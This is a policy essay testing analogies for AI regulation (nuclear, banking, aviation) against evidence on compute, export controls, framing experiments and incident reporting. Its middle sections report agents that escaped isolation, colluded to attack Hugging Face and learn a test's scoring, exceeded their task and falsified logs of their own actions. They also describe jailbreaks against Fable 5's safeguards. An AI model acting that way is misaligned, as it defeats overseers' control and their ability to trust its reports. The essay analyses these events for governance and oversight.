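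That figure is weaker evidence of slow diffusion than it looks. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the software began choosing the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. One product update removed a barrier that might have seemed to depend on human habits. People who expect fast diffusion can reasonably ask how many other barriers an update could remove, though it couldn't change a hospital's rules on who signs a prescription.

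Capability figures are similarly ambiguous. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. The second kind of agent is nearly useless for replacing staff, but its unreliability may not matter to an attacker who can try a thousand times.

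Even slow adoption wouldn't prove that AI is normal, as *AI is not normal technology* points out, because its impacts may arrive gradually at first and then become unlike anything earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their thesis is about the causal steps between capability and impact, not about a particular date. That means a single surprising result wouldn't refute the thesis, but it also makes the thesis harder to test.

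### One analogy or several

Some people conclude from such disputes that all analogies mislead. Matthew Barnett, in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), objects that people often use analogies in place of detailed arguments about AI itself. The electricity analogy, for example, suggests a uniform commodity, but two models can give a patient different diagnoses, so a second opinion makes sense. It also suggests a fixed supplier in each area, whereas developers sell the same model worldwide. Still, giving up analogies altogether would mean losing the lesson of the forty-year delay in electrifying factories, which nobody could have worked out by studying motors alone.

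*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses different comparisons for different questions instead of a single analogy. It compares AI with nuclear technology on irreversible risks, with the Industrial Revolution on work and productivity, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones on who can use it and who profits. It also proposes signs that AI is no longer developing like a normal technology, including systems that materially improve their own training without human oversight, harms that grow faster than oversight, and labour markets that AI overwhelms within months.

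This approach is more useful than arguing over which comparison is correct, but it doesn't settle what to do when the comparisons conflict. If a company wants to publish the weights of a powerful model, the nuclear comparison suggests that a government should refuse, while the computing comparison suggests that it should allow wide access. The government can't do both, so it must judge how dangerous that model is.

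Kapoor and Narayanan warn that mixing their view with forecasts of imminent superintelligence can produce an inconsistent "hodgepodge". Yet they say that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Thompson, for example, expects AI to change jobs at the pace of an ordinary technology but still wants governments to be able to stop a dangerous release.

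## The facts about AI on which the analogies disagree

A government deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights needs facts that no analogy can supply, such as how soon someone else will build an equivalent model. Much of the disagreement between the analogies is about five factual questions, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much stronger on some of them than on others.

### Can anyone count the dangerous input?

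An AI agency modelled on nuclear safeguards would have to count compute, and Thomas's self-regulatory body would use compute to decide which companies must join. Supervising a whole firm, as bank regulators do, doesn't depend on counting compute. Kapoor and Narayanan expect any single chokepoint to fail.

Thomas's design and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a developer wants to do that much training in 90 days, on chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second and average 40% of that speed in practice. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

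chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

Outsiders would probably notice a data centre with 32,000 advanced chips, but the number of chips needed for a given capability falls every year as algorithms improve.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Chips needed a year later for the same result |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 10,700 |
| 6 times | 5,400 |
| 16 times | 2,000 |
| 60 times | 540 |

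The usual estimate is three, and six is simply double that. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated three in 2024 for the period from 2012 to 2023, counting only pre-training, the first and largest phase of training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about three, but it uses the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Its figure is therefore more relevant to someone running a leaked model than to someone training a new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a project of Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, finds higher rates that are broadly consistent with earlier work.

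The two largest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of capability, the author took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it, and fitted a line to estimate how fast that compute fell. The median line showed it falling 16-fold per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gave 60-fold. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. For the developer in the example, that interval corresponds to a range from 16,000 chips down to 160.

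These figures measure catch-up, or how little compute a developer needs to match what another has already done. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought 60 was too high, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks, but agreed that three was too low.

Epoch AI's table of models shows how this can make a compute threshold treat similarly capable models differently. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 148 on Epoch's index of capabilities. Grok 4, which xAI released six months earlier, scores 147 and took perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 86 times as much. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 and took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch marks its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. If they are roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP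 would cover Grok 4 but not the other two.

The lag between closed and open models limits how long any control can last. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months it estimated earlier. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks suggest. That would make it closer to eight months, which is still less time than most legislatures take to pass a law.

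Counting chips also requires knowing where they are and who is using them. Smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Megaspeed, a Singapore company he discusses, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Chinese firms. American monitoring flagged Megaspeed in 2024, and officials inspected it on site in June 2025, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The US government has announced no charges against Megaspeed but has charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations, so diversion is at least partly detectable.

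The US restrictions of November 2026 on rented chips depend on who uses the chips as well as where they are sent. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said its new rule would bring controls on remote access closer to those on shipments. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit applies to linked data centres combined, and centres that already supply such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

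On the assumptions above, training a model like Kimi K2.5 on 750 chips would take more than seven months, so the limit is low enough to affect serious projects. It would not stay low enough if MIRI's highest estimate were right, because a capability that takes 32,000 chips now would need only about 540 in a year.

Better data could settle most of this disagreement. Developers would have to report their training compute, in confidence if necessary, so that regulators could measure how much less compute a given dangerous ability needs a year later. An audit matching the chips Nvidia has sold against known data centres and their users would show how many are unaccounted for. If most chips had a known user and the compute needed fell only threefold a year, a counting regime could work for several years with regular revisions. If it fell 20-fold a year, the regime would be obsolete soon after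 it was negotiated.

### Do failures spread or share a cause?

Bank supervisors assume that failures may coincide, while insurers hope they don't. Suppose twelve developers each have a 5% chance of a major accident every year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of three or more in one year is about 2%, and a shared fund could be fairly small. If a single flaw causes all the accidents, there is a 5% chance each year that all twelve developers claim at once. Each developer's risk is the same in both cases, but the fund would have to be several times larger in the second. Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience also depends on whether failures coincide, because several layers of defence are much weaker if the same flaw defeats them all.

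The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, to take a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

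The incident had both a shared cause and a means of spreading. An unintended fault in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and so the same reason to look for a way to cheat. They also used the same internal software service, which didn't keep them apart. Once in contact, agents recruited others and divided up the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Together, the agents achieved results that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked their own scores by running experiments to help the group.

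This is strong evidence that a fault can spread among agents that share an environment, as the comparison with automated traders predicts. It is weaker evidence for the comparison with banks, because all the agents belonged to one company. A systemic failure like those in banking would have to spread to other developers or affect them at the same time.

There are some signs of weaknesses common to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every safeguard in use anywhere is vulnerable to at least narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a few specific behaviours. But safeguards can all be vulnerable without being vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. To find out whether they are, regulators could try each serious new jailbreak on every frontier developer's models and record how often it works. Incident reports that named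 the cloud provider, contractors and software involved would reveal other shared causes. If most serious jailbreaks worked on only one company's models, the case for bank-style supervision would be much weaker and insurance would look more practical.

### Can an overseer measure the risk?

A FINRA-style regulator for AI, a licensed auditor and a bank-style buffer would all require someone to judge how dangerous a model is before it does harm. Nuclear-style inspectors would only have to check whether a developer had obeyed a limit, although someone would still have to set that limit. Courts would need the least advance knowledge of a model's dangers, because they can act after harm has occurred.

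METR's investigation illustrates what measurement involves, under better conditions than most evaluators get. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises over several visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. Even so, METR reports that its data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators also mistook part of one agent's name for a phase of a project, and learned of the error only on their third visit.

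In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent also succeeded in falsifying part of the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale. Bank examiners may find forged records too, but the loans they examine can't falsify records as an AI agent can. An evaluator who relies on an AI system's account of its actions needs an independent record to check it against.

METR had a milder form of the auditor's conflict of interest. It took no payment from OpenAI, but it depended on OpenAI for access. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected judgement calls in the drafting, although it stands by its conclusions.

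The tests themselves have faults. The hacking benchmark the agents were taking contained impossible tasks because it is hard to establish in advance whether a software flaw can be exploited. A low score could therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tasks are broken. Scores can also overstate how well a model performs in use, because developers may tune their models to public benchmarks and test questions can leak into training data.

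People can disagree about what a finding means even when they all have the same finding. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 after thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, two governments and outside organisations. Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way round its safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the workaround exposed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

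Anthropic and several partners have since begun to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale would at least let the two sides argue about the same quantities. Anthropic also says its new safeguard blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but that is little evidence of how well it would block a new technique.

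I would count the risk from frontier models as measurable if independent teams with equal access rated the same models, agreed on most of them, and gave worse ratings to the ones that later caused trouble. Bank supervisors can check their ratings of ordinary borrowers this way, but nobody has published such a check for these models.

### Do small failures come first, and are the worst harms reversible?

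Regulators of ordinary technologies learn from accidents. This works if small failures arrive before large ones, have the same causes, and leave time to act. Liability and insurance also rely on these conditions, while nuclear-style control is meant for technologies where those conditions may not hold.

If a weakness causes twenty small accidents for every catastrophe, in random order, the chance that a small accident comes first is 20 in 21, or about 95%. But if half of the possible catastrophes come from weaknesses that never cause small accidents, the chance that a small accident precedes the first catastrophe drops below half. Regulators would have to know which kind of weakness they faced, and a period without accidents would look the same in both cases.

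The attack on Hugging Face supports the hopeful view in one respect. It was serious enough to prompt investigations and pauses in training, and nobody has linked it to lasting, large-scale harm. Smaller failures came first, but they didn't prevent it. OpenAI asked METR to look at precursor activity from 26 June onwards, about two weeks before the attack, and METR mentions still earlier incidents during training. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last we get.

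Learning from a warning also takes time. METR published its findings six weeks after the attack, and its remit did not cover the causes in OpenAI's training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would remove the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and by the time it ended, open-weight models might be close to matching the system that failed.

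Whether people can undo a harm depends partly on who has the model's weights. Anthropic received the government's order about Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the same day that it was disabling the model for everyone. It could do this because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Moonshot could not withdraw Kimi K2.5 this way, because anyone may already have a copy. A developer can therefore largely reverse a mistaken release of a closed model, until someone steals the weights or uses the model to do something permanent, but can't reverse a mistaken release of open weights. A pandemic caused with either kind of model would be irreversible.

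A public register of incidents could answer part of this question within a few years. If investigators regularly traced serious incidents to causes that had already produced minor ones, governments could rely more on reporting and liability. A single severe incident without any precursor would be strong evidence against doing so. But that incident might be a catastrophe, and waiting for it means choosing the policy that suits ordinary technologies in the meantime.

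### Who holds the technology, and can states direct them?

Every institution in the earlier sections depends on some state's power to compel the companies that hold frontier AI. The export-control action against Anthropic tested whether a state could compel a company in its own territory.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US, could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for Americans too. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

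A government can stop hundreds of millions of people from using a model within hours, without a new agency or law. Its power to do so under existing law is less certain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to treat the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The Commerce Department also treated access over the internet as an export, although its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of software generally was not. Congress was considering a bill to grant that power, which suggests that the department may have lacked it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government didn't publish the order. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, and a ruling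 could settle the legal question unless the court decides that lifting the controls has ended the dispute.

Governments can also secure companies' cooperation without an order. That same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing power. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

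The action also showed the limits of that power. If Anthropic's tests are right, a foreigner who lost access to Fable 5 could have found the same flaws with Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government cannot switch off. National supervision can therefore control what leading American companies release, but controlling a capability that foreign developers share requires an agreement with their governments. It matters, then, how long a dangerous new capability stays with companies in one or two countries, and the open-weight figures suggest that this is usually a matter of months.

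Directing a developer is also not enough if the developer can't direct its agents. METR found that some agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. OpenAI hadn't authorised the attack, and could have complied with an order that week to stop it only by shutting the agents down.

### What each analogy assumes

The table sets out the answers on which the main analogies rely, with the evidence in the last row.

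| Analogy | Can anyone count the input? | Do failures coincide? | Can an overseer measure the risk? | Do small, reversible failures come first? | Can states direct the holders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspection | Yes | Either | Only compliance with a limit | Assumes they may not | Yes, in rival countries too |
| Arms race | Yes, if rivals are to reassure or deter each other | Either | Rivals' progress, at least | Either | Their own developers only |
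| Bank supervision | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Helpful for setting buffers | Yes, at home |
| FINRA | Only to decide who must join | Either | Yes, before release | Not needed if the tests work | Yes, at home |
| Insurance and liability | Not needed | Mostly no | Roughly, to set premiums | Yes | Courts must be able to reach them |
| Electricity | Assumes no | Mostly no | Yes, where people use it | Mostly yes | Regulators of each sector can |
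| Evidence by December 2026 | For large sites, but the number of chips needed is falling | Yes among one company's agents; unclear between companies | Poorly | Sometimes; recall is possible for closed models only | Yes at home, on uncertain legal grounds; not abroad |

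## Whether framing changes decisions, and how to test an analogy

A government could have good evidence on all five questions and still choose a policy because its officials first heard AI compared to a bomb or a bank. Psychologists have tested whether comparisons influence policy choices this much, and their best-known experiments are about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 Californian students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as hiring police or building jails, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others proposed social reforms,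 such as better schools. Only 15 students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most of the rest pointed to the statistics.

Four online experiments then explored how the metaphor worked. Changing one word in the first sentence from "beast" to "virus" produced a similar gap, 71% to 54%. The gap disappeared when the report contained no metaphor and participants instead thought of a synonym for one of those words before reading it. When asked which part of the problem they would investigate, 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. The metaphor had no detectable effect when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that people use an early metaphor to organise the facts that follow. If so, a comparison at the top of an official's briefing matters more than one at the end.

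Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the study with more controls. They added a neutral version of the report ("Crime is a problem") and one that removed other phrases suggesting an animal or an illness, such as "defense systems have weakened". In two of their four experiments, they also asked participants for their policy preferences before showing them the report. The metaphor made no difference in any of the four, although the largest had 1,026 participants. Average support for enforcement did rise after people read the report, whichever version they saw. On a scale from 0 to 2, it went from 1.16 to 1.44 among Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among Americans.

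In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from the largest of the four experiments with data from a new one of their own. When they counted neighbourhood watches as reform, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group chose enforcement. Under the old classification, the difference between the groups reversed. The new classification is reasonable, but the effect is fragile because its direction depends on how one answer is coded.

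Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran a simpler test, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better schools. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. The researchers report a statistically significant effect because more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two percentages directly is less convincing, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time, and psychologists usually want less than 5%. Political party mattered much more, with 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats choosing patrols. In 2011, the same researchers had found that a metaphor could divide people more than party did.

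Other attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In two experiments with about 350 people each, *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* (2015) used more sentences with beast or virus language and found only limited support for an effect. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* reports that the effect appeared again. The average effect across dozens of experiments on political metaphors is about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to raise support for a policy from 50% to about 54%.

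Scholars who analyse real political language tend to report stronger effects than experimenters do. According to *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion*, this may be partly because the metaphors they study are more negative and extreme, and partly because their methods differ. Someone who analyses a speech usually can't observe what its audience would have thought without the metaphor. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, adds that researchers define a "frame" inconsistently, so they may credit a metaphor with effects that have another cause. Reading a single word in a report on crime also involves much less exposure than hearing a year of speeches about a race with China.

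### Experiments and surveys on AI

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about an AI arms race in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist argument, a warning about the risks of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or no further argument, then asked about military investment in AI and cooperation with China. Most of the messages had little effect, but the warning reduced support for investing more in military AI. So describing AI development as a race doesn't necessarily increase support for military investment, at least if the description includes the dangers.

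Another common worry is that comparing AI to nuclear weapons distracts people from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

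Neither study asked people to choose between an inspectorate, bank-style supervision and a self-regulatory body after hearing AI compared to a reactor, a bank or a stockbroker. An experiment on that choice would need a neutral text for comparison and a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 54%, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group, or nearly 10,000 for the three analogies and the neutral text. The original beast and virus experiment had about 240 in each group.

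The public's own comparisons mostly describe what AI is like to use or live with. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain why. They collected 11,790 valid answers and sorted about 90% of them into 20 dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. To score how human each metaphor made AI seem, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34%, and a similar measure of warmth rose by 41%.

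The metaphors and these scores together accounted for 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it. "God", "brain" and "thief" were among the best predictors, and people who chose "thief" trusted AI less. The survey can't show that the metaphor caused the distrust, since people may have chosen "thief" because they already distrusted AI. Trust in a product is also different from an opinion on how to regulate it, since someone may happily use a chatbot and still want inspectors in the laboratory that made it.

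### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Officials know more than survey participants and may argue about a decision for months. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified documents and interviews to study how President Johnson's advisers reasoned about Vietnam in 1965.

They drew on three main precedents. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and the usual lesson was that concessions to an aggressor lead to a larger war. In Korea, American troops had driven back a communist invasion in 1950, but China entered the war when those troops advanced into the North. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had defeated the French, which suggested that the Americans might lose too.

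Khong considers Korea the most influential of the three because it helps explain how the United States fought, as well as why. Munich was a reason to fight but not to show restraint. Korea suggested that intervention could work if it didn't provoke China, which fits Johnson's choice of gradual bombing and ground troops without an invasion of North Vietnam. In Khong's account, Korea mostly encouraged intervention, whereas the Rockefeller Foundation's essay presents it as a warning against a quagmire.

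George Ball, the under secretary of state, attacked the comparison with Korea in a memorandum of October 1964. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had a UN mandate, a stable local government and an ally willing to fight, and that it faced an open invasion instead of an insurgency. His colleagues kept using the analogy, although they were able to criticise others. One of them, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memorandum in June 1965 explaining why the French experience was a poor guide. Khong concludes that policymakers tend to choose analogies by surface resemblance and to keep them after someone has shown their faults, because they interpret new information to fit the analogy.

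A sceptic could say that the advisers had decided to fight for other reasons, such as American credibility, and used history to justify the decision. Khong replies that the advisers used the same analogies in private, and that the Korean analogy explains specific choices that a general wish to fight does not. But officials also try to persuade one another in private, so this evidence can't rule out the sceptic's explanation. Together with the experiments, it suggests that a passing metaphor has little effect on most people, while a precedent that officials have used for months may be hard to dislodge. It is therefore best to examine a comparison before anyone drafts a law based on it.

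### Ways to check a comparison

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to test analogies, and described their methods in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They recommend first listing what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, then listing the similarities and differences between it and each precedent that comes to mind. The lists take minutes to write, and to write them people must identify which of their beliefs come from the comparison.

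One of their cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. A new influenza virus had infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Officials did not know whether it would spread beyond the base, but they feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and the government suspended the programme in December after some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder. By then it had vaccinated more than 40 million people.

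During the planning, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what new evidence would persuade the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. Neustadt and May turned his question into a general test of any presumption. Someone using their lists to assess a proposed inspectorate for AI might write that training a frontier model takes thousands of chips (known), that this number will fall, but at an uncertain rate (unclear), and that the worst dangers lie above a compute threshold (presumed). Alexander's question would then be what a model below the threshold would have to do for officials to give up the presumption.

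Lawyers need such checks because they rely heavily on analogies. According to the Institute for Law & AI, extending an existing law to a new technology is often easier than writing another, and lets officials avoid reopening old political bargains. In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard warn that the choice of analogy can settle a legal question before anyone has discussed what the law is meant to achieve. An analogy that works for one legal question may also mislead on another. For example, treating a chatbot as a product might help an injured user sue its maker, but does little to help a court decide whether giving people abroad access to the chatbot counts as an export. Such mistakes last longer in law than in a policy memo because later courts may have to follow the first ruling.

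Using several precedents makes it easier to see which features matter. The Institute for Law & AI notes that early debates about nanotechnology drew on both asbestos and genetically modified organisms. Someone who compares nanotechnology to asbestos might test what the particles do to the lungs, while someone who compares it to modified crops might propose labels and public consultation. In negotiation experiments by Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner, people who compared two cases with the same underlying solution were more likely to use that solution later than people who studied the cases separately.

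Comparing cases can still mislead if all of them are successes, and reformers mostly copy institutions that have survived. Suppose 20 industries set up self-regulatory bodies and only four last. All four employed technical experts, so someone who studied only the survivors might credit the experts for their survival. But if 14 of the 16 failures also employed experts, only 4 of the 18 bodies with experts survived, or 22%. Experts may still have helped, but employing them was not enough to ensure survival.

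### A test in six steps

These methods can be combined into a short procedure for anyone who wants to copy an institution:

1. Name the function that the institution is supposed to perform for AI.
2. State the mechanism by which it performs that function in the source.
3. List the conditions that the mechanism needs.
4. Check each condition against evidence about AI.
5. Look for similar institutions that failed, and find out why.
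6. Repeat the exercise with a rival analogy and see whether the recommendation changes.

Maas's list of 55 comparisons is a convenient source of rival analogies. An analogy that fails this test may still offer concepts and warnings of the kind Hatz found in nuclear history, but it shouldn't serve as a blueprint.

### Incident reporting modelled on aviation

Jay Clayton has considered making AI developers report incidents, and aviation is an obvious model. Reports could be used to punish careless companies, inform the public or help developers learn from one another's failures. These purposes conflict because people are less candid in a report that may be used to punish them. The purpose tested here is learning, so that a fault behind a minor failure at one company does not cause a disaster at another.

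A 1974 crash shows why aviation needed a way to share safety warnings between airlines. A TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance to land, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

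The United States now uses two kinds of reporting. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, and the board investigates them independently of the regulator. Its accident reports can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Pilots and others can report smaller problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The European Union requires reports of many smaller events, usually within 72 hours, and protects people who report honest mistakes.

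So aviation reporting relies only partly on compulsion. A duty to report crashes is easy to enforce because crashes are hard to hide. But a near miss may be known only to the crew, and regulators learn about it because the crew is safer reporting it than keeping quiet. Investigators then look for causes that could recur elsewhere, and regulators can order every airline to make the necessary repair.

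For AI, the benefit of sharing near-miss reports depends on how many developers have the same fault. Suppose twelve developers have it, and each has an independent 10% chance of a near miss in any month. Without sharing, each developer has a 10% chance of a warning that month. If all twelve share reports, each has a 72% chance of at least one warning. If only one developer has the fault, reports from the other eleven give it no extra warning.

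| Condition | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what to report | Regulators publish lists of events | Developers and officials have disagreed over how serious a jailbreak was |
| Honest reporting is safer than silence | Legal protection, and thousands of pilots among whom a reporter can stay anonymous | Perhaps a dozen developers, so a report may identify its source even without a name |
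| Investigators can reconstruct the event | Flight recorders and legal powers | Logs, some of which agents have falsified, and access by invitation |
| Small failures precede large ones with the same cause | Often | Sometimes |
| Operators share equipment or methods | Many airlines fly the same aircraft | Some shared tools and cloud services, but mostly separate models |
| A correction reaches everyone in time | Regulators can ground or modify a fleet | Developers can quickly restrict closed models but can't recall open weights |
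| Reports don't help attackers | Usually true | A description of a jailbreak may let readers repeat it |

Several mismatches change the design. With so few developers, removing names won't protect the company that reports, so the law would have to. It could bar officials from using a prompt and honest report as the sole basis for a fine, while keeping their power to stop a dangerous model. Officials need that power, but a developer that remembers what happened to Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers found a workaround has a reason to stay silent. The penalty for concealment would therefore have to be much larger than the cost of a temporary suspension.

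The duty should also cover failures inside the laboratory, where the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face appeared. Employees and outside testers would need a confidential way to report directly to the investigators, because the company might not recognise the event or might not want to report it. The investigators would need a legal right to see logs that the agents can't edit.

Aviation's first attempt at confidential reporting, which the Federal Aviation Administration ran itself from 1975, failed because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the following year and solved the problem. An AI scheme run by the same officials who bring prosecutions or impose export controls would have the same problem. CAISI would be a better recipient for reports, provided that enforcement stayed with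 other agencies.

Health care is a larger warning, because hospitals deliberately copied incident reporting from aviation. England began a national reporting system in 2003, and it was receiving about two million reports a year by the late 2010s. Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues compared one large hospital's reports with its patients' notes in *Sensitivity of Routine System for Reporting Patient Safety Incidents in an NHS Hospital* (2007), and found that the reporting system had detected only 5% of the incidents that harmed patients. Carl Macrae argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that health care had copied the collection of reports and neglected the investigation that makes them useful. In Gentner's terms, hospitals had copied a visible feature of aviation safety without enough of the causal system behind it. An AI agency could make the same mistake by counting every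 blocked request as an incident. It would do better to require reports on a narrow class of events and fund enough investigators to study each one.

The best rival analogy is the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. A researcher who finds a security flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, then waits a fixed period, often 90 days, for a repair before publishing the details. This practice fits jailbreaks better than aviation does, because it assumes that attackers will read whatever is published. The deadline also keeps a company from delaying a repair indefinitely. But the analogy fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, since nobody had found a clearly defined flaw to repair and the cause may have been how OpenAI trained its agents. Publishing a jailbreak after 90 days would also be dangerous if developers still couldn't block it or if the model had open weights.

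The two analogies therefore support different rules. When an agent escapes its limits or takes harmful actions without permission, a report should be compulsory, and serious cases should also be independently investigated. Jailbreaks should be reported first to the developers whose models might share the weakness, and CAISI should decide when it is safe to publish more. Both rules depend on the same kind of protection for people who report. Neither would replace testing before release, because reports cover only failures that have already happened.

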